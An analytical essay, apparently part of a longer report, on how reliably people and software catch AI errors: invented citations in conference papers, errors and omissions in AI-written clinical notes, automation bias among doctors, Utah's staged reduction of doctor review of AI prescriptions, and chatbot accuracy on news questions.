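Leading conferences also accept papers with invented references. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and its staff checked the references it flagged. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that they confirmed 100 references in 53 papers as probably invented. Each paper had passed review by three to five experts. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences over two years. Half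 of those papers came from one conference, EMNLP 2025.

The experts who missed these invented references probably didn't check for them, so their misses don't show that experts can't recognise one. arXiv doesn't ask its moderators to audit reference lists, and reviewers spend most of their time on a paper's methods and results. Before AI, they had little reason to suspect that a neatly formatted reference was fake. Book publishing has had similar trouble, with invented quotations appearing in *The Future of Truth*. A fair comparison of software and people on this kind of error has to account for the fact that people look up almost no references, while the software looks up all of them.

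When Topaz's team did its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers, according to Retraction Watch. Meanwhile, other authors may copy the references. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, warns that one unreliable paper can be cited and summarised in review after review until its claims look like a consensus.

Copied references also make automatic checks less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them, with no sign of the work itself. Their method counts a title as real if several papers have cited it, so a fabricated title will pass if enough papers copy it. A stricter check would require the text of the work or a record from its publisher, but it would also flag more real publications that are obscure.

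The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that arXiv now threatens authors with a one-year ban if they submit unchecked AI output, including invented references. Like the fines in court, the ban punishes the author after someone has noticed the error. The article also describes researchers' proposals to check references automatically before peer review and to screen published papers. An open-source program for checking citations, CiteAudit, already exists.

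Neither proposal would deal with real papers cited for claims they don't support. Zhao and colleagues believe that such citations are more common than invented ones. Checking titles against a catalogue can't reveal them, so the checker has to read the source, as with misstated court rulings.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, in which an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached the full review stage. The reviews took less than a day in total and cost under a dollar per paper, which suggests that software could at least attempt to check the references in every submission. However, the trial tested general reviewing, not reference checking, and every paper also had at least two human reviewers. Among the reviewers and conference officials who answered a survey, 47% agreed that the AI review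 had found problems a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught.

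## Doctors reviewing AI-written notes and messages

Editors and peer reviewers probably missed invented references because they weren't looking for them. Doctors who use AI for paperwork are expected to check for errors, because they have to correct and approve each draft. AI scribes listen to a consultation and write the visit note. Other systems summarise a patient's record, for example when the patient leaves hospital, or draft replies to patients' messages from an online portal.

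How hard a draft is to check depends on the document. A doctor reviewing a visit note can compare it with what she remembers of the visit. She can check a reply to a patient against the patient's message and record. A summary of a long record is harder to check, because a full check means reading the record, which is the work the summary was meant to save her.

The 2026 research review *For the record* reports that AI scribes take about a minute to draft a note after a 15-minute visit. In simulations, clinicians then spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft.

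### Inventions and omissions

A draft can include something that nobody said, such as a drug the patient doesn't take, or leave out something important, such as an allergy. A doctor reading the draft may notice the invented drug and question it. But nothing in the draft would prompt her to check for the missing allergy, so she has to remember the conversation well enough to know what the note should contain, perhaps at the end of a day with twenty other patients. *For the record* also concludes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot for this reason.

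Most of the detectors described so far have the same weakness, because they check only the claims that a text contains.

### How often the drafts are wrong

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

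| | Invented or wrong content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that inventions were much more likely than omissions to be major errors. But omissions were so much more common that there were still over three times as many major omissions as major inventions. Omissions, which are harder to notice, therefore made up most of the potential harm.

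These averages come from 18 experiments with different instructions and workflows. In one, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, and that experiment accounted for 25 of the 84 major inventions. One of the best set-ups produced only 3 inventions in 25 notes, 2 of them major, and 54 omissions, all minor.

The best AI notes in the study by Asgari and colleagues averaged about 0.1 inventions and 2.2 omissions. An earlier study they cite found an average of one error and four omissions in notes written by people, so the best AI notes may have been more accurate than human ones. However, the two studies used different reviewers, and Asgari's team picked its best set-ups after trying them on the same small collection of transcripts. The team also had a commercial interest, since the 2024 preprint lists their employer as Tortus AI, a London company, and some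 of the instructions they tested came from their own product.

A more direct comparison also found little difference between people and AI. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records and found 11 inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries and 12 in the clinician-written ones. One AI summary said that a doctor had increased a diabetes drug because the patient's condition was getting worse. In fact, the patient had tolerated the lower dose well, and the repeat blood test hadn't been done yet. Someone reading quickly would probably miss the error, because the dose increase was real and the invented reason was plausible.

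*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives reported hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest matches the rate from Asgari and colleagues. The checklist also cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

The mix of errors varies too. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations, 10 of them major, and only one omission in a 2026 test at a Japanese hospital. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record patients' medicines. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 details wrong: 36 were incorrect entries and 10 were omissions. In one case, it recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

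Studies of scribes in everyday use often rely on clinicians to report errors. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a 2026 trial in outpatient clinics, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations, and a fifth of those saw them frequently. The hallucinations included drugs, allergies and blood pressure readings that had never come up. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians considered the scribe safe as long as someone examined every note before submitting it. The study's evidence on safety came from clinicians auditing their own notes.

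A doctor who misses an error when approving a note may well miss it again when auditing the note, so these reports probably understate the number of errors. That would be a problem for any clinic that used the reports to decide when to phase out review, as a Utah pilot is doing with AI prescriptions.

### What doctors catch

Planted errors, like those in DeepFact, give a better measure. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained a significant error:

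- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 7 and 9 doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged, so at least four must have edited each one and still left the error in. A clinic that counts edits to check whether its doctors are reading the drafts would not have noticed a problem with those doctors' reviews.

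Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

Doctors in real clinics might catch a larger or smaller share of errors. Those in the simulation knew that no patient would receive the messages, which may have made them less careful. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most drafts were fine, and vigilance could fall further in a clinic where errors are rarer. The simulation also had no group of doctors writing replies from scratch, so it can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis without a misleading draft.

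Review has worked much better on notes produced by speech recognition, an older technology. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, whereas a language model's mistakes usually read well. A doctor correcting her own dictation also knows what she meant to say.

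More careful reading would presumably catch more errors, but editing can already be slow. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 portal conversations between patients and their primary care doctors and compared AI drafts with real replies. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves.

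### Checking a summary against the record

Software can read a long record in full every time. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that compares a text about a patient with that patient's record. An AI model splits the text into single claims and the notes in the record into facts. For each claim, the software finds up to 50 relevant facts. The model then labels the claim as supported, not supported or not addressed by the record, and explains why.

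One AI-written summary said that doctors had given a patient a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The nursing notes said the tube was for a procedure, and VeriFact labelled the claim "not supported".

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. They had 25 clinicians label 13,290 statements, with three clinicians judging each one. The majority label counted as correct, and more doctors stepped in when all three disagreed. The results for the AI-written summaries were:

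| Unit checked | Agreement between two clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

The paper's abstract compares the 92.7% with the 88.5% and suggests that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician, but one figure is for sentences and the other is for single claims. On single claims, VeriFact and the average clinician are almost equal.

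Even that comparison favours VeriFact, because it was scored against a majority label, while each clinician was scored against another individual clinician, who also makes mistakes. If two clinicians each choose the correct label 94% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on only about 88.5% of claims. By this rough estimate, VeriFact was somewhat worse than a typical clinician on single claims and about as good on sentences, where a clinician would choose the correct label 92% of the time. VeriFact's scores also come from the best of 72 combinations of settings.

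Most of the claims in the AI-written summaries were supported, so a checker that approved everything would also have had high agreement. Agreement is more informative for the claims that at least one of the three clinicians marked as not supported, where it averaged 34% between pairs. When only one clinician objects, one of the three pairs agrees, which is 33%, so the typical objector was probably alone. Some of these objections must have been wrong, but whenever a lone objector was right, the other two clinicians had missed the error and the majority vote labeled the claim as supported.

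The clinicians worked for 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per judgment. One short summary that Chung and colleagues use as an example contains 30 claims, so a doctor working at that pace would need more than an hour to check a single paragraph. No clinic has time to do that for every document, so the realistic alternative to VeriFact is a quick read by a busy doctor, who would probably catch fewer errors than the clinicians in this test did.

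VeriFact has plenty of room to improve. It ran on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, and its accuracy was still rising at 50 facts per claim, the most the team tested. The same model wrote the summaries, which may have made it more likely to accept its own mistakes. The team has published the clinicians' labels as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), so other researchers can test newer models on the same claims.

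VeriFact has two other limits that a better model wouldn't remove. It treats the record as true, but records contain old misdiagnoses and outdated text copied from one note to the next. It also can't detect omissions. Software could look for them by searching the summary for each fact in the record, as Asgari's reviewers did by hand with their transcripts. It would then have to judge which missing facts matter, since a summary is supposed to leave out most of the record.

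It also makes more sense to run the software before the doctor reviews the draft, and to give her the results along with it. Doctors often know things that aren't in the record, for example from talking to the patient. If a doctor adds this knowledge to the draft before the software checks it, the software will flag some of her correct additions. On summaries written by doctors, VeriFact's agreement with the majority label on single claims fell to 79%, even when "not supported" and "not addressed" counted as the same label.

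### How much of the problem is automation bias

Doctors may miss errors because they are rushed, because they don't know the right answer, or because they trust the draft too much. Only the last is automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably. Both conditions are common in clinics. Approving a draft is usually quicker than rewriting it, and most of the doctors in Biro's simulation liked the tool.

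Relying on AI may also weaken the skills reviewers need. The same report cites a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI after three months of working with it.

Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. One group received correct suggestions, and the other received some with serious errors. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the errors were in three of the six cases, and that the doctors who saw them scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others.

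AI-Rx describes this as a 14-point reduction caused by exposure to AI. The difference between the two scores is 11.6 points, so the 14 may be an adjusted estimate. More importantly, both groups had access to AI, and the higher-scoring doctors had correct advice on all six cases, so part of the gap may be the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects.

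Some research suggests that experts are less prone to automation bias than these results imply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that five of the studies that found the bias recruited online crowd workers for tasks they had no stake in. Three studies of experts doing work that matched their real jobs found much weaker evidence of bias, and all four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks. The specialists in DeepFact rarely gave up a correct judgment for the agent's wrong one. But Biro's doctors were experts too, and answering patients is part of their normal work. One difference is that DeepFact's specialists had to examine one claim at a time and had already judged it themselves, whereas Biro's doctors saw a finished reply that they only had to approve.

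### Ways to make the review work better

One remedy is to warn the doctor when a draft is likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 AI-trained doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The doctors assessed six fictitious cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light with an accuracy rating for each recommendation. The software calculated each rating by averaging the ratings of three AI models from different families.

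The doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The warned group received both kinds of information together, so the trial can't show which one helped. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, far more than a doctor would see in practice.

The figures from Asgari and colleagues give an idea of how a similar warning might work on visit notes. Their notes averaged 29 sentences, with an invention in roughly two notes out of five. If software highlighted 90% of the invented sentences and wrongly highlighted 5% of the others, a doctor would see just under two highlights per note, which seems manageable, and about one in five would be a real error. The best set-up made 3 inventions in 25 notes. If those notes were equally long, only about one highlight in fourteen would be a real error, and doctors might start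 to ignore the highlights.

Highlighting could also cause doctors to miss errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people in aviation and similar work overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag. A doctor who gets used to reading the highlighted sentences may pay less attention to the rest, and highlighting can't mark information that was left out.

Linking each sentence to its source would help the doctor check any she doubts. She could click on a drug's name and see the line of the transcript where the patient mentioned it. Neither of the trials with planted errors tested this, but research on other AI tools suggests it could help. Liu and Gao summarise that research as showing that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Checking should be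 that easy with a link to one line of a transcript, but a link to a 40-page record might only make the claim look well supported.

A third approach is to have the doctor decide before she sees the AI's answer. Liu and Gao cite research in which this reduced overreliance, but a trial with doctors had mixed results. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 doctors diagnose fictitious cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw its analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answers first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doctors using only conventional resources scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

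The trial doesn't show that doctors should always look at the AI's answer first. Having doctors decide before they see that answer is meant to protect against bad advice, and this trial contained little of it. GPT-4 scored 87% on its own, and Everett and colleagues planted no errors in its advice, so doctors who followed it were usually right. The doctors and the AI together did no better than the AI alone, as was true of the average human–AI team in earlier research.

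Everett and colleagues also found that the doctors influenced the AI. When a doctor answered first, her answer went into the AI's prompt, and in 48% of the sampled cases the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of her diagnoses. When the AI went first, this happened in only 3%. A clinic that wants two independent opinions should therefore leave the doctor's answer out of the AI's prompt and show her the AI's answer only after she has given her own.

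After a visit, and before reading the AI's draft note, a doctor could take half a minute to list the diagnosis, any changes to medicines and anything else the note must include, then compare her list with the draft. Writing the whole note first would make the draft pointless. The list might be especially useful for catching omissions, though it wouldn't cover everything. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, a 2025 comparison of scribes, found that they most often left out patients' social circumstances, normal findings and symptoms that patients had reported, and a hurried doctor might leave out some of those too.

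## Utah's staged removal of doctors' review of AI prescriptions

Utah has published a schedule for reducing doctors' review of AI prescriptions in stages. Doctors first approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy, then review prescriptions after they have gone out, and finally review only a sample. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that three pilots approved in October could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review.

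The doctors in these pilots check both the AI system's facts and its decision. When the system proposes renewing a blood pressure drug, the doctor checks whether it has the right dose and a full list of the patient's other medicines, and whether the patient should stay on the drug. The decision can be wrong because of a missed allergy, or because of poor judgment even when every recorded fact is right.

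Utah normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax such a rule for one company and one product, initially for up to 12 months, if the agency that regulates the profession also signs. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main purpose is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change.

### New prescriptions for acne

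Nolla Health began its pilot on 5 October 2026. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay a $4.99 subscription, answer health questions and upload photographs of their face. The AI recommends a treatment, and patients then check in every week.

The AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. Automatic rules called hard stops must block certain patients or pass them to a clinician. These patients include anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

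The office requires two independent doctors to approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. Accounts of the later stages differ. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that doctors would review prescriptions after the fact for roughly the next 500 patients. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that this stage ends at the 500th patient and is followed by a weekly sample. The office describes weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly samples of at least 10% in the third.

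The office lets Nolla advance after the 100th patient only if the doctors and the AI agree in at least 95% of cases and the AI misses no hard stops, "across hundreds of cases". That requirement is hard to reconcile with a first stage of 100 patients, unless Nolla has to stay in it for longer or can count earlier tests. Fadul says the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

### The earlier pilot for renewals

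Another company, Doctronic, has a simpler task but covers a much wider range of medicines. Its AI can renew a clinician's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't change the dose or start a new drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy counts nearly 200 medicines that it can renew. They include inhalers, antidepressants, contraceptives and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, but no controlled substances.

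The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and passes the case to a doctor if the dose or schedule has changed. It then asks the patient about side effects, allergies, new conditions and other medicines. It also passes complex cases and those with conflicting information to a doctor, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor.

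The original terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. Reviewing doctors were to judge whether each renewal was appropriate, whether the AI had taken an accurate medication history, and how well it had screened for drug interactions and assessed symptoms.

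| | Nolla Health | Doctronic, original terms |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors review before the medicine is issued | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Doctors review afterwards | Next 400 to 500 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| Doctors review a sample | At least 10% a month | 5–10% a month |

The original agreement listed several performance measures, such as how often the doctors agreed with the AI, but set no passing scores. The state later tightened the first threshold. Doctronic must now fill 250 prescriptions in a group of medicines before that group can advance, and the office must approve the move.

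About three months after the launch, every prescription still needed a clinician's authorisation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents during that period. Doctronic rated the cases where its AI and the doctors disagreed from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

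The absence of incidents shows little about how safe the AI would be on its own, because doctors could stop its mistakes before they reached a patient. The disagreements are better evidence, but the update doesn't report how many there were.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the doctors find no errors in Nolla's first 100 cases. If the AI's true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 3%. Finding no errors would therefore rule out error rates above about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. After *n* cases without an error, the upper bound is about 3/*n*, so 500 such cases would lower it to 0.6%.

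Even one or two errors raise the bound considerably:

| Cases reviewed | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.95% | 1.25% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.38% | 0.50% |

These are the highest error rates that fit the record, and the true rate may be much lower. After one error, Nolla would need nearly 160 cases to bring that maximum back down to 3%.

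Utah's 95% standard allows five disagreements in 100 cases. If exactly five occur, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10%. A disagreement is not necessarily an AI error, because the AI may be right or both choices may be reasonable.

The rule against missing any hard stops is stricter, but only patients who should have triggered one provide evidence of whether the AI meets it. If the first 100 patients included five such cases and the AI caught all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of them in the long run. Nolla can partly make up for the small number of cases by testing the rules on invented patients. A program that blocks anyone whose recorded age is under 18 should do so every time, but these tests won't show whether real patients give their true age.

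All these figures assume that the doctors notice every error. In the simulation with AI-drafted messages, at most 7 of the 20 doctors caught any given error. If a single reviewer in Utah did no better, finding no errors in 100 cases would rule out only error rates above about 8%. With two reviewers who miss errors independently, it would rule out rates above about 5%.

Reviewers also can't catch errors caused by information that neither they nor the AI have. If a patient forgets to mention a drug and the prescription records don't list it, the doctor and the AI will both miss it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records.

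### Rare harms, new models and new patients

A few hundred cases are too few to reveal rare, severe harm. If one prescription in 10,000 seriously injured someone, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no such injury in 500 cases. It would take about 30,000 cases without such an injury to rule out a higher rate. Some harms also appear only weeks after the doctor has approved the prescription.

An overall patient count can miss problems with particular medicines. Doctronic's original threshold of 250 patients covered nearly 200 medicines, an average of little more than one patient per medicine. A group of medicines with only ten renewals, all correct, could have moved to the next stage with the rest even though its error rate might have been as high as 26%. Requiring 250 prescriptions per group lowers that upper limit to 1.2% if all 250 are correct.

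Even a single group can contain very different drugs. Doctronic's original list puts aspirin and apixaban in the same class. If the state uses those classes as its groups, 250 aspirin renewals could help move apixaban to the next stage.

The calculation also assumes that the AI stays the same. Doctronic's proposal included using patients' outcomes in the AI's training and regularly updating its clinical guidelines. Each change makes the earlier cases weaker evidence about the current version. The company could recover some of that evidence by running stored cases through the new version and asking doctors to review only those where the decision changed.

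New groups of patients raise a similar problem. Fadul hopes that Nolla can eventually treat patients as young as 13. Teenagers' skin, habits and other medicines may differ from those of adults, so the count should restart from zero for them.

Monthly samples may take a while to reveal that an AI system has got worse. Suppose an update raises the error rate from 0.5% to 2%, and doctors read 100 of the next month's 1,000 prescriptions. They would have an 87% chance of finding at least one error. But they would have had a 39% chance before the update, so finding one error wouldn't show that the system had got worse. The 900 prescriptions they didn't read would contain about 18 errors. Doctronic also planned to have an AI model review every patient interaction, which might catch some of these if it didn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first system.

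### Cheaper care and the doctors' objections

Utah's main argument for the pilots is that care is hard to get. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Zach Boyd, who directs the state office, also cites long waits and high prices. A renewal costs $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, while Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit with a doctor. Less routine work could also leave doctors more time for serious cases, and Fadul would rather have dermatologists treating melanoma than basic acne.

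The narrow scope of Nolla's pilot is a good argument for it. The wrong acne cream will usually cause irritation or a few wasted weeks, and the patient can stop using it. An error rate just under 3% might be acceptable in this pilot, especially if most errors were minor.

It would be much harder to accept for a blood thinner, where a missed interaction can cause serious bleeding. But a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke, so slow renewals are dangerous too. Doctronic argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI's questions could make renewals safer. To find out, the state would need doctors to review a sample of ordinary renewals as closely as they review the AI's.

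Doctronic also cited a study, co-written by its chief executive, of its AI in 500 urgent-care visits. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and the study found no clinical hallucinations. The true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, by the calculation above. Treating urgent-care patients is also a different task from renewing long-term medicines.

Doctors on the state's licensing board objected to the renewal pilot in April 2026. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that every refill requires a clinical reassessment to adjust doses and check for side effects and new drug interactions, and that without one, patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also complained that the state hadn't consulted it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, the board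 wanted the pilot "immediately suspended".

The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a doctor reviewing every refill. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that the department declined to end the pilot. The department's reply was a fair answer about the risk to patients at the time, but not about the risk in later phases, when doctors review prescriptions after they are issued or not at all.

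A better reply to the board's main objection is that Doctronic's AI asks about most of the things the board listed, and patients can get only a limited number of refills before they have to see a clinician. The risk of outdated treatment is harder to dismiss. A patient may feel fine on an old drug when a better one exists, and the AI would have to recognise this and refer them to a doctor. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the state office to discuss the pilots.

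Dinsmore, a law firm, describes a more basic concern that the AI is practising medicine. The state answers that a licensed doctor's name is on every prescription and that patients keep their right to sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm.

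But a doctor whose name is on a prescription may not have read it. In the original Doctronic agreement, the licensing agency also promised not to enforce certain professional conduct rules against doctors who only lend their names to the AI's renewals and have no direct contact with the patient. The office tells patients in its public guidance that licensing standards for the responsible doctors are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with that promise unless the state has since changed the term.

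### What would bring full review back

Nolla must report any critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, such an event pauses automatic prescribing and returns the pilot to full review by doctors. The same rule covers a pilot in which AI provides physical therapy.

The original Doctronic agreement has no automatic trigger of this kind. If the company fails to meet its obligations, the office can demand a plan to fix the problem, and it can end the pilot at any time for any reason.

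The office's public guidance also doesn't give an error rate in the monthly samples that would bring back full review. Minor errors might therefore increase gradually for months without any single case being serious enough to bring it back. One possible rule would be to return to full review after two or more errors in a monthly sample of 100. Each month, this rule would have a 60% chance of restoring full review if the error rate were 2%, and a 9% chance if it were 0.5%.

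## Checking claims about the news

Software that checks claims by searching can look up the usual dose of a drug, but it can't find the death toll of an earthquake that struck an hour ago until someone has counted the dead or phoned the people who are counting. A human reviewer with only a search engine is no better off. People have the advantage when they can get new evidence, for instance by going to the scene or calling a hospital.

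Until someone establishes the facts of a news event, the right answer to a question about it is that nobody knows yet. False claims don't require that work, so they often appear online first. NewsGuard (2025), which rates the reliability of news sites, put false claims from June 2025 to 11 chatbots. In 40% of cases, the chatbots repeated the claim or gave no answer. NewsGuard says this happened because the claims had spread widely before there was accurate reporting for the chatbots to find. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 leading chatbots repeated a different set of false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. The two figures don't establish a trend, because the claims differed and the first figure also counts non-answers.

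### What journalists found in AI answers

One of the largest studies of AI answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In the study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and the organisers didn't choose them for difficulty. The broadcasters asked the assistants to use their reporting where possible, and lifted any technical blocks that kept AI systems from accessing it.

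In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had written them. They judged each answer by the facts as they stood on the day the assistant gave it. An inaccuracy counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

| Problem | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |
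| Any problem | 45% |

The 45% includes answers that were right but had missing or irrelevant links, so it is not a rate of factual errors. It would be about 34% without Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. About one answer in five was materially wrong, and this rate varied little among the four assistants, from 18% to 22%.

Broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, so their journalists might have rated the answers strictly. Project teams rechecked every significant issue, which should have removed some unfair ratings. But they rechecked only the flagged answers, so they couldn't find errors that the first journalist missed.

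The share of answers with significant problems other than sourcing varied a lot by question, from 9% when assistants were asked how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup to 47% when they were asked how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake. The earthquake happened about two months before the test, so better figures existed by then. But early reports stay online, and the Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates.

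Copilot named Francis as the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death. Catching an error like that doesn't require a reporter, because software could compare the two statements, or check the dates of the sources and use the latest one. Many of the mistakes in the study were similar, in that the assistant had failed to use facts that someone had already established.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two tests, the share of the BBC's answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The overall fall is probably not due to chance, but the fall in accuracy problems could be, because the first test had only 362 answers and the second had 237.

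The assistants in the study ran on models that are now old, such as GPT-4o. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures.

A smaller test from July 2026 is more encouraging. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions based on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, but all six chatbots rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed it.

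The chatbots also left falsehoods entirely unchallenged less often than search engines did. A search engine left a falsehood entirely unchallenged if every relevant link on its first page of results repeated it. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either.

NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 stories, so the test shows how chatbots perform after someone has investigated a story. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are wrong more often where there are many dubious sources and few reliable ones.

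### Before and after a fact-check appears

The British charity Full Fact tested whether its work changed AI models' answers, and published the results in August 2026. From February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were investigating, then put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before publishing their article and again afterwards.

They recorded 39 major errors over five months, but several entries cover more than one model, so the second row below counts each model's wrong answer separately.

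| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the list | 33 | 6 |
| Wrong answers by individual models | 60 | 7 |

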